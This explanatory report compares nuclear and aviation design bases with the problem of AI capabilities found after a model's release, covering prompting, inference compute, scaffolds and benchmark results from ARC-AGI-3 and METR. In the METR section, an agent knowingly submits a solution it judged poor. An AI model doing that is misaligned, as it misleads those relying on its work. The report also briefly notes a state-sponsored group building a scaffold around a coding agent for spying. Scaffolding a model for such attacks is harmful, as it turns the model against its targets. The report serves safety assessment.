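# The design basis and AI capabilities discovered after deployment

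## What a design basis is and what it assumes

A design basis is a written account of what a hazardous system must do and the conditions under which it must still do it. Engineers use the idea for reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, whose failure can kill people who had no part in running them. The builder names the accidents the system must survive, shows by calculation and test that it survives them, and records the results. The regulator approves the system based on that record, and the operator must then keep the system as the record describes it.

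Researchers are now trying to build something similar for trained AI models. They usually use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases fit AI badly, because people find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. How much that matters depends on what a design basis assumes. The nuclear version is a useful example because US regulators have written down nearly all of it.

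### The definition in US nuclear rules

Section 50.2 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.2) defines design bases as the information that identifies the specific functions of each structure, system or component, and the values or ranges of values that designers have chosen for its controlling parameters as "reference bounds for design". A controlling parameter is a measurable quantity on which the function depends, such as a pressure or a flow rate. Designers may take the values from accepted good practice or derive them by analysing the effects of a postulated accident. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), a manual from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, reproduces and explains the definition.

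For example, the auxiliary feedwater system is a set of backup pumps whose function is to carry leftover heat away from the reactor core when the main water supply fails. Its values include a minimum flow in gallons per minute, which the pumps must reach within a certain number of seconds and against a certain maximum pressure. The emergency diesel generators must start automatically when the plant loses outside power, and the voltage may never drop below 75% of normal while they pick up their loads. NEI leaves most of the other numbers blank because each plant has its own.

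A plant's design basis includes only what its safety analysis relies on, so most of what engineers know about the plant falls outside it. For example, the design pressure of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, belongs to the design basis because the analysis relies on the containment to hold radioactive material in. The design pressure of the auxiliary feedwater pipes does not, because the analysis relies on that system only to remove heat. A pipe that falls short of its rated pressure therefore leaves the system inside its design basis unless the defect is bad enough to stop the system from cooling the core.

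Practitioners have found it hard to decide what belongs in a design basis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, admitted in a 2000 draft guide, *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases*, that its own staff had applied the definition inconsistently. Its inspectors had also found in the mid-1980s that some operators were not keeping their design basis information in adequate order. The NRC's July 2026 proposal for a wholesale revision of its reactor rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would still leave the definition unchanged.

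### A broken pipe, from postulate to plant

A water-cooled reactor keeps its fuel from overheating by pumping water past it under high pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, which is called a loss-of-coolant accident. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the chain reaction stops, so the plant has to get water back to the core quickly. The federal rule for this accident is *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR).

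The analysis starts by assuming an event, whether or not anyone expects it to happen. Operators must assume pipe breaks of different sizes in different places, up to a "double-ended rupture of the largest pipe in the reactor coolant system", in which the pipe breaks completely and water pours from both ends. They must calculate enough cases to be sure that they have included the most severe one.

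For each break they then work out what the emergency cooling system would achieve, using an "evaluation model": computer programs plus all the assumptions and input values that go with them. They must check the model against experiments and estimate its uncertainty, so that there is a high probability of the real result staying within the limits. (They may instead follow a set of modelling features that the NRC has laid down in advance.)

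The metal tubes that hold the fuel, known as cladding, may not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C) in the calculation. Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced by hot metal and steam may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can still cool, and the cooling must last as long as the decay heat does. Engineers chose the temperature and oxidation limits largely as stand-ins for the coolable shape, which is harder to calculate directly. In 2007 the operator of Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, reported a calculated peak of 2,110 °F for its worst break, 90 °F below the limit.

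All this goes into the final safety analysis report, the operator's master description of the plant. It covers the equipment, how each part must perform and the methods used to show that it can. The NRC reviews the report before it grants a licence, and the operator must keep it up to date. The report is part of what eCFR's *Definitions* for licence renewal call the "current licensing basis", the full body of obligations in force at a given plant, which also includes other requirements and the operator's written commitments.

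The operator is then held to these numbers even when the plant has not changed. Anyone who finds an error in the cooling calculation must estimate its effect. If the error shifts the peak temperature by more than 50 °F, the operator must report it to the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for reanalysis or other action. Smaller errors must be reported at least once a year. If the corrected result breaks a limit, the operator must propose immediate corrective steps. A correction that raised the calculated peak by 100 degrees would have put Palo Verde over the limit with no change to its equipment. Nuclear regulation therefore already has a procedure for dealing with a problem discovered in an unchanged plant, which matters a good deal for AI.

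### Four assumptions

That procedure works because four things are roughly true of a reactor.

An approved plant stays largely the same. Its steel and concrete age slowly, and its operators know when they have altered it. The rule on alterations, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, refers throughout to the facility "as described" in the safety analysis report, so everyone has a fixed text to compare the plant against. Operators must write an evaluation for each change they make on their own authority and keep the record until the licence ends. They need a licence amendment before making changes with larger effects on safety.

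A reactor's hazards can be listed. For large water-cooled reactors, the NRC has long worked from a standard catalogue of accidents in its review plan, and events "beyond design basis" get lighter treatment or none. The catalogue doesn't need to include every possible accident. The complete rupture of the largest pipe, for example, stands in for all smaller breaks, and the size of that pipe limits how large a break can be. The NRC says that the catalogue can have limited applicability to newer designs, which is one of its reasons for proposing a general definition of "design basis event", a phrase that Section 50.2 had used for years without defining.

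A design basis assumes that failure rates are stable enough to estimate. Large pipe breaks are so rare that operating records cannot supply a rate, so the NRC asked a panel of experts to estimate one in a 2008 study. The agency used a benchmark of one break per 100,000 reactor-years, or one every thousand years across a fleet of a hundred reactors. In pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, that frequency corresponded to openings 6 to 10 inches across, compared with about 30 inches for the main coolant pipes. The agency then set its dividing line between smaller and larger breaks at a larger size, to allow for uncertainty and for causes the panel had not considered.

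This figure matters because, under the 2026 proposal, operators who opted in could treat breaks above the dividing line as beyond the design basis and analyse them with less demanding assumptions. They could assume that outside power stays on and that no second failure occurs at the same time. They would still have to show that the plant could cope with the largest break. According to NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), slides for a public meeting in August, the agency expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. Estimates like this figure also become outdated. When NRC researchers revisited the old numbers almost twenty years later, they identified scenarios that the earlier studies had missed or underestimated.

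Operators can measure and limit a plant's operating conditions. Design bases include the bounding conditions under which equipment must work, and a plant has instruments that show whether it is within most of them. In NEI's examples, the oxygen in the containment of a boiling-water reactor has to stay below a set percentage during normal operation, and the backup feedwater may not exceed a set temperature. An operator who wants to use a component outside its reference bounds must first evaluate that use, because the rules class it as a test or experiment.

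Lee and colleagues describe the classical safety case in similar terms, with precise specifications, hazards that analysts can identify systematically, and components that give the same output for the same input. The last condition is too strict for reactors. The cooling rule has operators estimate their uncertainty, which would be pointless if everything were predictable, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with probability and with drift in operation. A design basis can include a random quantity as long as its distribution doesn't change.

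### What a trained model is

The models behind chat assistants are stored as very large files of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each part of an artificial neural network influences the parts that follow. The weights start out random. A training program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it responds usefully to requests.

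A pump's designer chooses the flow rate before drawing the pump. No one ever writes down a list of what an AI model will be able to do. Lee and colleagues write that a model's abilities are "discovered after training rather than defined before it".

To produce an answer, the network takes the text so far and computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities:

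p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here the sum runs over all tokens *j*, and *T* is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next, a process called sampling. A low temperature concentrates the draw on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose that the most likely token has a probability of 95% at every step. The chance that a 100-token answer contains only the most likely token at each step is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Since each token depends on everything before it, one early difference can lead two answers to different conclusions. The same prompt can therefore produce a correct solution on one run and a wrong one on the next, with the same weights. Developers can set the temperature to zero so that the software always takes the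 most likely token, but small rounding differences between computers can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

A prompt is the text given to a model, including any standing instructions that the company running it places before the user's message. Its wording can affect what the model is able to do. A model that fails to solve a problem stated by itself may solve it when the prompt also includes a few worked examples or a request to reason in steps.

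A model on its own only outputs text. A scaffold is software that uses this text to take actions. The prompt describes a format in which the model may issue commands. When the model outputs a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, and this loop can repeat hundreds of times. Scaffolds may also store notes between sessions, make many attempts at one task and keep the best, or have several copies of the model work together. People call the combination of model and scaffold an agent.

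Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Unlike prompts and scaffolds, it changes the model's weights, so the result is a different file, though it may well be sold under the old name.

### A chat assistant that became an agent

This report uses one invented but ordinary example from here on. A developer trains a general-purpose model and releases it as a chat assistant. Before the release, its staff test the model in conversation, look for dangerous answers, fix what they can and write up the results. Some months later, a second company buys access to the model over the internet and builds it into an agent that runs code. Customers describe a change they want in their software, and the agent reads the files, writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. The second company has never seen the model's weights, and the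 developer may know little about which machines the agent can reach.

The second company has changed the approved system by building new parts around the weights, and the developer can replace the weights without notice. The list of hazards covered bad answers in a chat window but not the deletion of a customer database, and nobody knows of a worst case, like the break of a reactor's largest pipe, that would bound the list. The failure rate from the chat tests applies to short conversations, and no one has grounds to expect the same rate over hours of commands or after the next rewrite of the prompt. Operating conditions are not limited either, because customers can type anything, and the second company cannot measure how far a request is from those the developer tested.

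## When physical design bases proved incomplete

No reactor has had quite a finished list of accidents or a fixed record to check it against, though reactors seem to have both when compared with a chat assistant. US regulators have added accidents to the list while plants were running, and some engineering beliefs behind approved designs have turned out to be false.

### Accidents added while the plants were running

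A scram stops a reactor's chain reaction quickly by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. Ordinary disturbances, such as a turbine cutting out, happen many times in a plant's life, and designers counted on the scram to work every time. In June 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama failed to go in fully when operators shut the reactor down. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey failed twice in four days because circuit breakers stuck, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. Regulators had argued about this kind of accident for more than a decade before the NRC issued a rule on it, 10 CFR 50.62, in 1984. The rule requires pressurised-water reactors, for example, to have equipment that starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps and trips the turbine when a scram fails. This equipment must be separate from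 the shutdown system and of a different type.

Regulators dealt with power failures in much the same way. Safety analysts had assumed that a plant could lose outside power and one of its diesel generators at the same time, but not outside power and all its generators, which engineers call a station blackout. By the 1980s many plants had lost outside power completely, generators had failed to start in numerous tests, and a few plants had briefly lost both sources. In 1988 the NRC issued 10 CFR 50.63, which requires every plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time, four or eight hours for most plants, and then recover.

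The NRC gives both rules as examples of requirements it imposed because operating experience revealed risks outside the original set of design basis events. It never added either accident to that set. Operators may handle them with ordinary equipment and less pessimistic calculations. A plant's obligations can therefore grow while its official list of design basis events stays the same.

The blackout rule assumed that power would return within hours. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and the diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami far higher than the one in the plant's design basis flooded the generators and the switchgear. The blackout lasted for days, and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated in 2008 that a wave much higher than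 the design basis was possible, but had not raised the plant's defences. In 2012 the NRC ordered US operators to prepare for losing all power indefinitely, although their own plants had not changed.

### A plant outside its own analysis

When crews refuel a reactor, they move used fuel into a deep pool of water that keeps it cool. The safety analysis for Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut treated moving about a third of the core as the normal case. For years, though, crews moved the whole core at each refuelling, sometimes sooner after shutdown than the analysis allowed. This put more heat into the pool than the operator had shown its cooling system could handle in normal use.

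George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the plant, pressed the issue, and in 1995 the NRC confirmed that the refuelling had gone outside the design basis. No accident had happened, but the reactor shut down for refuelling that November and never ran again. In 1996 the NRC made every US operator explain how it knew its plant matched its design basis. In 1999 the agency rewrote its rule on plant changes because operators had been applying the old criteria inconsistently.

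The NRC had approved Millstone's pool and fuel, and only the way people used them had changed. A company makes a similar change when it uses a chat assistant's original weights to build a coding agent. But Millstone had a written limit, so an engineer could show that the crews had crossed it.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Better record-keeping would have caught the problems at Millstone, and Tokyo Electric had a warning in its own calculation. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) uses an aircraft as his main example to argue that some failures come with no such warning, and that careful engineers can approve a design for good reasons that turn out to be wrong.

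On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 on a short flight between Hawaiian islands, lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, and injuring 65 people. The pilots landed the plane.

Boeing's designers had expected that the metal skin might tear and tried to make a tear harmless. They divided the skin into panels 10 inches square, with reinforcing strips called tear straps along the edges. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to change direction, so the skin would flap open around a single panel. The controlled loss of air would alert the crew while the rest of the fuselage held together.

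The engineers behind this design thought the largest tears would come from a broken engine blade flying through the fuselage, and they allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. They knew that repeated pressurisation produces tiny cracks around rivet holes, known as multiple site damage, but they believed no such crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections.

Boeing tested both beliefs. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open safely. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the cycles in the aircraft's design life, and found no major cracks. Later they tested an old airframe, which also performed as they had calculated.

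The aircraft that failed differed from the test sections in several ways. Boeing had built it in 1969, and it had spent years in warm, salty air. The glue between the sheets of its skin had not bonded properly, because workers had to apply it from a refrigerated tape that gathered condensation if it was too cold and set too early if it was too warm. Salt water got into the gaps and corroded the metal, which put stress on the rivets. Small cracks then formed at many neighbouring rivet holes in a row. They joined almost at once into a single crack more than 40 inches long, which ran past the tear straps.

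Boeing had counted pressurisation cycles because its engineers believed that cycles determined fatigue. They therefore left out salt, age and bad glue, so the test could not have revealed that these factors mattered. Downer argues that engineers must simplify every test, and that they use the theory they are checking to decide what to leave out. A perfectly representative test would have needed hundreds of aircraft and decades of flying.

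This reading of the accident is open to dispute. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed the airline's maintenance programme, and the industry already knew that some early 737s had bonding faults that caused cracks. Aloha replied that it had complied with all the relevant federal orders. Downer concedes that the case is open to other interpretations and offers it as an illustration. But even if better inspections would have saved the aircraft, the straps failed to stop the tear, and Boeing and its regulator had approved the fuselage partly because they expected the straps to stop large tears.

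### Epistemic accidents and normal accidents

Downer calls this kind of failure an epistemic accident, one that happens because a technical assumption proves false even though people had reasonable grounds for holding it. The term is a response to the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which argued that some systems will have disasters however well people run them.

A normal accident comes from small faults that combine. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, moisture from a blocked filter interrupted the flow of water to the plant's cooling system. Valves on the backup supply were closed, a tag hid the light that would have shown this, and a relief valve stuck open while its indicator suggested it had shut. Any one of these faults alone would have been a nuisance. Perrow thought such combinations were most likely in systems that are complex, with many parts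 that interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one event leads to the next before anyone can step in.

Downer argues that nobody can foresee normal or epistemic accidents, but that the two differ in most other respects. Epistemic accidents are more likely in innovative systems, where engineers have less experience to draw on. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials partly because they would have lost decades of knowledge about how sheet metal ages. Epistemic accidents can also recur, because a false assumption is present in every aircraft that relies on it, while a normal accident needs a coincidence that will probably never happen again. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months of each other from the same cause. The first wreck lay in the sea, and investigators could not work out before the second accident that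 stress was concentrating at the corners of the windows.

Engineers also learn more from epistemic accidents. They learned little about valves from Three Mile Island because they already knew that valves could stick. But after the Aloha accident, the industry revised its understanding of how fuselages fatigue and how inspectors should look for damage, and no similar accident has followed.

Downer's claim that epistemic accidents are unavoidable seems right for them as a group, because nobody can know in advance which of their well-supported beliefs is false. The claim is weaker for any particular accident. If Boeing had pressurised an old, badly bonded fuselage in salty air, it might have found the problem. Downer also warns that companies could use the idea to escape blame. Fukushima was not an epistemic accident, because the operator had already calculated that a much higher wave was possible.

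A dangerous ability discovered in a released AI model can closely fit Downer's description. The technology is new, and the developer may have tested sensibly and concluded in good faith that the ability was absent. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so other users can find whatever one user has found. The coding agent can also have accidents of Perrow's kind, because it runs commands in sequence faster than a person can check them.

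### The 2026 proposal to sort events by frequency

Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, told the NRC to adopt thresholds, based on data where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". The definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the agency's July 2026 proposal carry out that order, and a draft guide, DG-1454, sets out the thresholds. Because the thresholds are only guidance, an applicant could justify a different approach without asking for an exemption.

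Applicants would estimate how often each initiating event, the first thing to go wrong, would happen. The more frequent events would form the design basis, which applicants would analyse with the traditional pessimistic methods. They could use more lenient assumptions for rarer events, as with the largest pipe breaks. According to the NRC's August slides, they could assume for these events that all equipment works unless the event itself disabled it. They would still have to evaluate the main uncertainties and any "cliff-edge effects", where slightly worse conditions produce a much worse outcome, as when a wave just clears a sea wall. Events below the lowest threshold would get no regulatory treatment unless a specific rule covers them.

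The NRC chose initiating events because estimating the frequency of whole sequences of failures would usually require a full risk assessment, which its older rules do not require. But station blackout and failed shutdown are both sequences that begin with a fairly common event, such as a loss of outside power, and become dangerous because the backup also fails. An applicant who looked only at the frequency of the first event would not discover them. The proposal keeps the existing rules on both, preserving the lessons of the 1980s, but the next such sequence would have to be discovered some other way.

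The NRC says plants adopting the definitions might also shorten their lists of events by dropping those they determine to be "non-credible". This makes sense if the frequency estimates are good, and the agency already uses frequency thresholds for tornadoes, hurricanes and earthquakes, where it has long records. The estimates are least reliable where Downer's argument applies. If asked before 1988 how often fatigue would tear a 737 past its straps, an engineer would have given a tiny number, based on the best theory available.

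The comment period closed on 31 August, and the proposal was still pending in late October. gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the first major reactor rule completed under the order was a different one, which lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor programmes. If the July proposal becomes final, its definitions would bind new applications submitted at least 180 days after it takes effect. Existing plants could choose whether to adopt them.

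### Slow revision of a stable object

Much of what makes reactors and aircraft safe came from accidents and near misses after approval, so an incomplete list of hazards does not by itself rule out a design basis for AI models. An incomplete list is workable for physical systems because they change slowly and because someone has the authority to make operators act on new findings.

The aircraft in the Aloha accident was 19 years old, and many others of the same type were still flying, so inspectors could apply the lesson immediately. Reactors last even longer, and the NRC is considering how to handle plants whose operators want to run them for more than 80 years. Downer reports that in 1980 the head of the Federal Aviation Administration told Congress that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process". A developer may replace an AI model within months of releasing it.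 Only some of the lessons from the old model will apply to the new one, and nobody can say in advance which ones.

The NRC can also order changes to a plant it has already licensed, known as backfits. It must usually show that the change would substantially improve safety and justify its cost, but not when the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. The executive order called for "stringent thresholds" for requiring design changes after construction has begun, and the July proposal would set such thresholds for plants built to pre-approved designs. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a second proposal, which would change how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants in general.

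## How a released model gains abilities

Suppose the coding agent does something its developer never saw in testing, such as breaking into a server. The model may have been able to do this at release, but nobody had yet prompted it in the right way. Or the company that built the agent may have given the model something it lacked before, such as a tool, a dataset or further training. Writers on AI safety often treat the two cases as one. Lee and colleagues discuss both under the heading "post-deployment capability discovery", where they mention fine-tuning and changes in prompting.

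Nuclear rules distinguish errors in a plant's safety analysis from changes to the plant. An ability that was in the weights all along resembles an error found in the cooling calculation, because the system is the same and the record was wrong about it. An ability added later resembles a new pump. Change control, the procedure that decides which changes to an approved system need a new approval, relies on somebody knowing about the change, so it cannot catch an ability that nobody has noticed.

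A rough test separates most abilities a model had at release from those added later. The model had an ability from the start if people can bring it out by changing only what they type and how much computing they use, with the weights and surrounding software left as they were at release. If the ability appears only after someone supplies new software, data, equipment or altered weights, it was added later.

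### A taxonomy and a unit of measurement

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of "non-model gains", which are improvements in an AI system that don't require a better base model (the model as it leaves its developer's ordinary training). Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops models. An inference gain comes from using more computing power during inference, when the trained model runs. A systems gain comes from prompts, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning for a narrow use. An asset gain comes from combining the model with data, expertise or equipment that its developer does not have.

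They expect three further sources to matter more in future: embodiment, where a model controls a robot; continual learning, where a model keeps learning during use; and diffusion, the combined effect of many AI systems interacting, for example in financial markets.

Goemans and colleagues conclude that rules relying on testing a model before release become less effective as more of the progress comes from elsewhere. For that argument, they can class both a clever prompt and a fine-tuning run as systems gains. A design basis needs to separate the two, because only fine-tuning changes the weights.

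These gains are hard to compare, since ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a reading test mean different things. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model was trained with an amount of computing *C* and then improved, the gain is *C′/C*, where *C′* is the estimated amount of computing needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the improvement.

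For example, researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of maths, factual knowledge and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 20. Teaching the small model to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute. Some of their other estimates:

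| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Several copies of a model working as an agent | more than 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 |
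| A second model picking the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Further training on cleaned science and maths text | more than 67 on maths, about 5 on other science | about 10% | 1 |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. The researchers ran no new experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate, and many of the estimates are lower bounds. The gains are also narrower than those from extra training usually are. Training a model on human examples and ratings produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests.

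### Better prompts

A prompt gives a model text without changing the model itself. In 2022 researchers found that large models solved many more reasoning problems when the prompt contained a phrase such as "let's think step by step". The phrase works because it leads the model to write out intermediate steps, which it can then use, as a person does with sums on paper.

The weights were the same before and after the discovery, so this is a clear case of a discovered ability. The gain was typically bigger in larger models, so a developer who had tried the phrase only on a small one might have concluded that it did little.

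Developers now routinely train models to reason at length, so the phrase itself matters much less. Goemans and colleagues think the standard prompting schemes are now so common that they do not change anyone's judgement of a model's safety. Skill in prompting still matters, though. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) described the model as very intelligent but bad at working out what its user wants, and as highly useful to people who knew how to draw out its intelligence.

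A customer of the coding agent can therefore find a more effective wording by accident. Nobody has to approve the wording, and the customer can post it online the same day.

### More computing at the time of use

Running a model costs computing every time, and a user who pays for more can get more out of it. One method is to try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

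1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Repeated tries help only if someone can recognise the success. This is easy when a program has to pass a set of tests or an attack has to open a server, but much harder for an essay. Repetition does not help a model that makes the same mistake every time.

Another method is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. According to Goemans and colleagues, this did little for early models. Developers later used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, to train models to use the extra time well. The turning point was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024.

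With enough extra computing, a weaker model can match a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that raised a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 to the level of o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. They also report that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

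These are discovered abilities by the rough test, but what a developer discovers depends on how much it spends. A developer who spends $10 on each test problem learns what the model can do for $10, and somebody else may be willing to spend $10,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models reason for longer, so a developer can sometimes see where extra spending begins to add little. However, how scores rise with spending also depends on the software around the model.

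### Scaffolds and tools

With a scaffold and tools, a model can do things that no prompt would get it to do alone. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, a program for inspecting other software as it runs. According to Goemans and colleagues, in 2024 it became the first agent built on a language model to find a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. The model alone could have suggested where to look for a flaw, but it could not have run the program to check. Outsiders can build such systems too. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a spying campaign.

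Big Sleep's engineers clearly added an ability, but the most striking recent scores are harder to classify. They come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize. A model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with human players.

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, which ARC Prize's *Results* lists under 17 November. But it scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5%, but 49.8% with the standard scaffold.

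The standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarises long conversations so that earlier work stays available. A fuller breakdown for an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, appears in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
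|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model needed memory rather than longer reasoning. With the adapted scaffold, it scored almost 97% even when its extended reasoning was switched off, and it used about half as many tokens on the games it solved under both arrangements. The standard column alone would suggest that it needed to reason for longer, because its score there more than tripled between the low and maximum settings.

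OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on simple-looking games. OpenAI's engineers found in July that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

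OpenAI sells access to its models and so has an incentive to prefer tests that make them look good, but ARC Prize later found the same effect in its own runs of GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize had defended the standard scaffold as the fair way to compare models from different companies. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It has a point about comparing models, but a safety assessor needs to know what a model can do for someone who has set it up well, and 70.3% is too low an estimate of that.

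By the rough test, the adapted scaffold adds an ability because its software is different. But OpenAI had trained its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, already let them do so. People using those products had the stronger system from the start, though the benchmark results didn't show it. The rough test should therefore consider the software people actually use, which may differ from the software used to measure the model's abilities.

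A model that has somewhere to run code can also build parts of its own scaffold. ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in a more generous setup of this kind. For a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way around, then added one for combat, one to predict the patrols' movements, and one to check those predictions against what happened. Nobody had listed these tools in advance, and a coding agent can write similar ones on a customer's machine.

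### When a better scaffold makes no difference

In February 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reported that Claude Code and Codex did not get more out of a model than a generic scaffold does, despite Anthropic's and OpenAI's extensive work on them. METR measures this by time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

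METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, which is little more than the basic loop of commands and results. It ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a general-purpose scaffold in which some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. METR then resampled the results many times to see how much luck was involved. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

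METR raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens in case the company scaffolds needed more, but the estimate barely changed. The transcripts suggested a different problem. People normally use these products interactively and check in on the work, but nobody does this in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help to a nonexistent user, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

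This is good evidence against a large difference and weaker evidence against a moderate one. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model adapted to the Codex scaffold. METR's researcher doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter to a safety assessor. The measure is also noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, argues that METR's suite has too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. A METR employee agreed in the comments that the uncertainty was large but said the differences between models were generally significant. Another commenter noted that scaffolds seem to make a big difference on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

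The METR and ARC-AGI-3 results are compatible because the plainer scaffolds lacked different things. ARC Prize's standard scaffold withheld the model's own reasoning, which it needed on every move. METR's scaffolds already gave the model a working loop, tools and millions of tokens, and to-do lists and elaborate instructions added little. A scaffold matters a great deal when it supplies something the task requires and the model cannot replace, such as memory, a debugger or a way of checking answers. Once those are in place, further refinements matter much less, and the best scaffold may depend on the model. In METR's preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

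A tool could make one dangerous task much easier without noticeably raising an average over many software tasks. METR's result is therefore a reason for a safety assessor not to worry much about which general-purpose coding agent a customer picks, but a specialist agent is still a concern.

### Restricted data and equipment

Some users can give a model knowledge that its developer could never have tested it with. Goemans and colleagues mention government expertise in nuclear physics, undisclosed software flaws, data on enhanced pathogens and classified instructions for making weapons. Only a few organisations can add abilities in this way. They know they have done so, but are unlikely to tell the developer much about the result.

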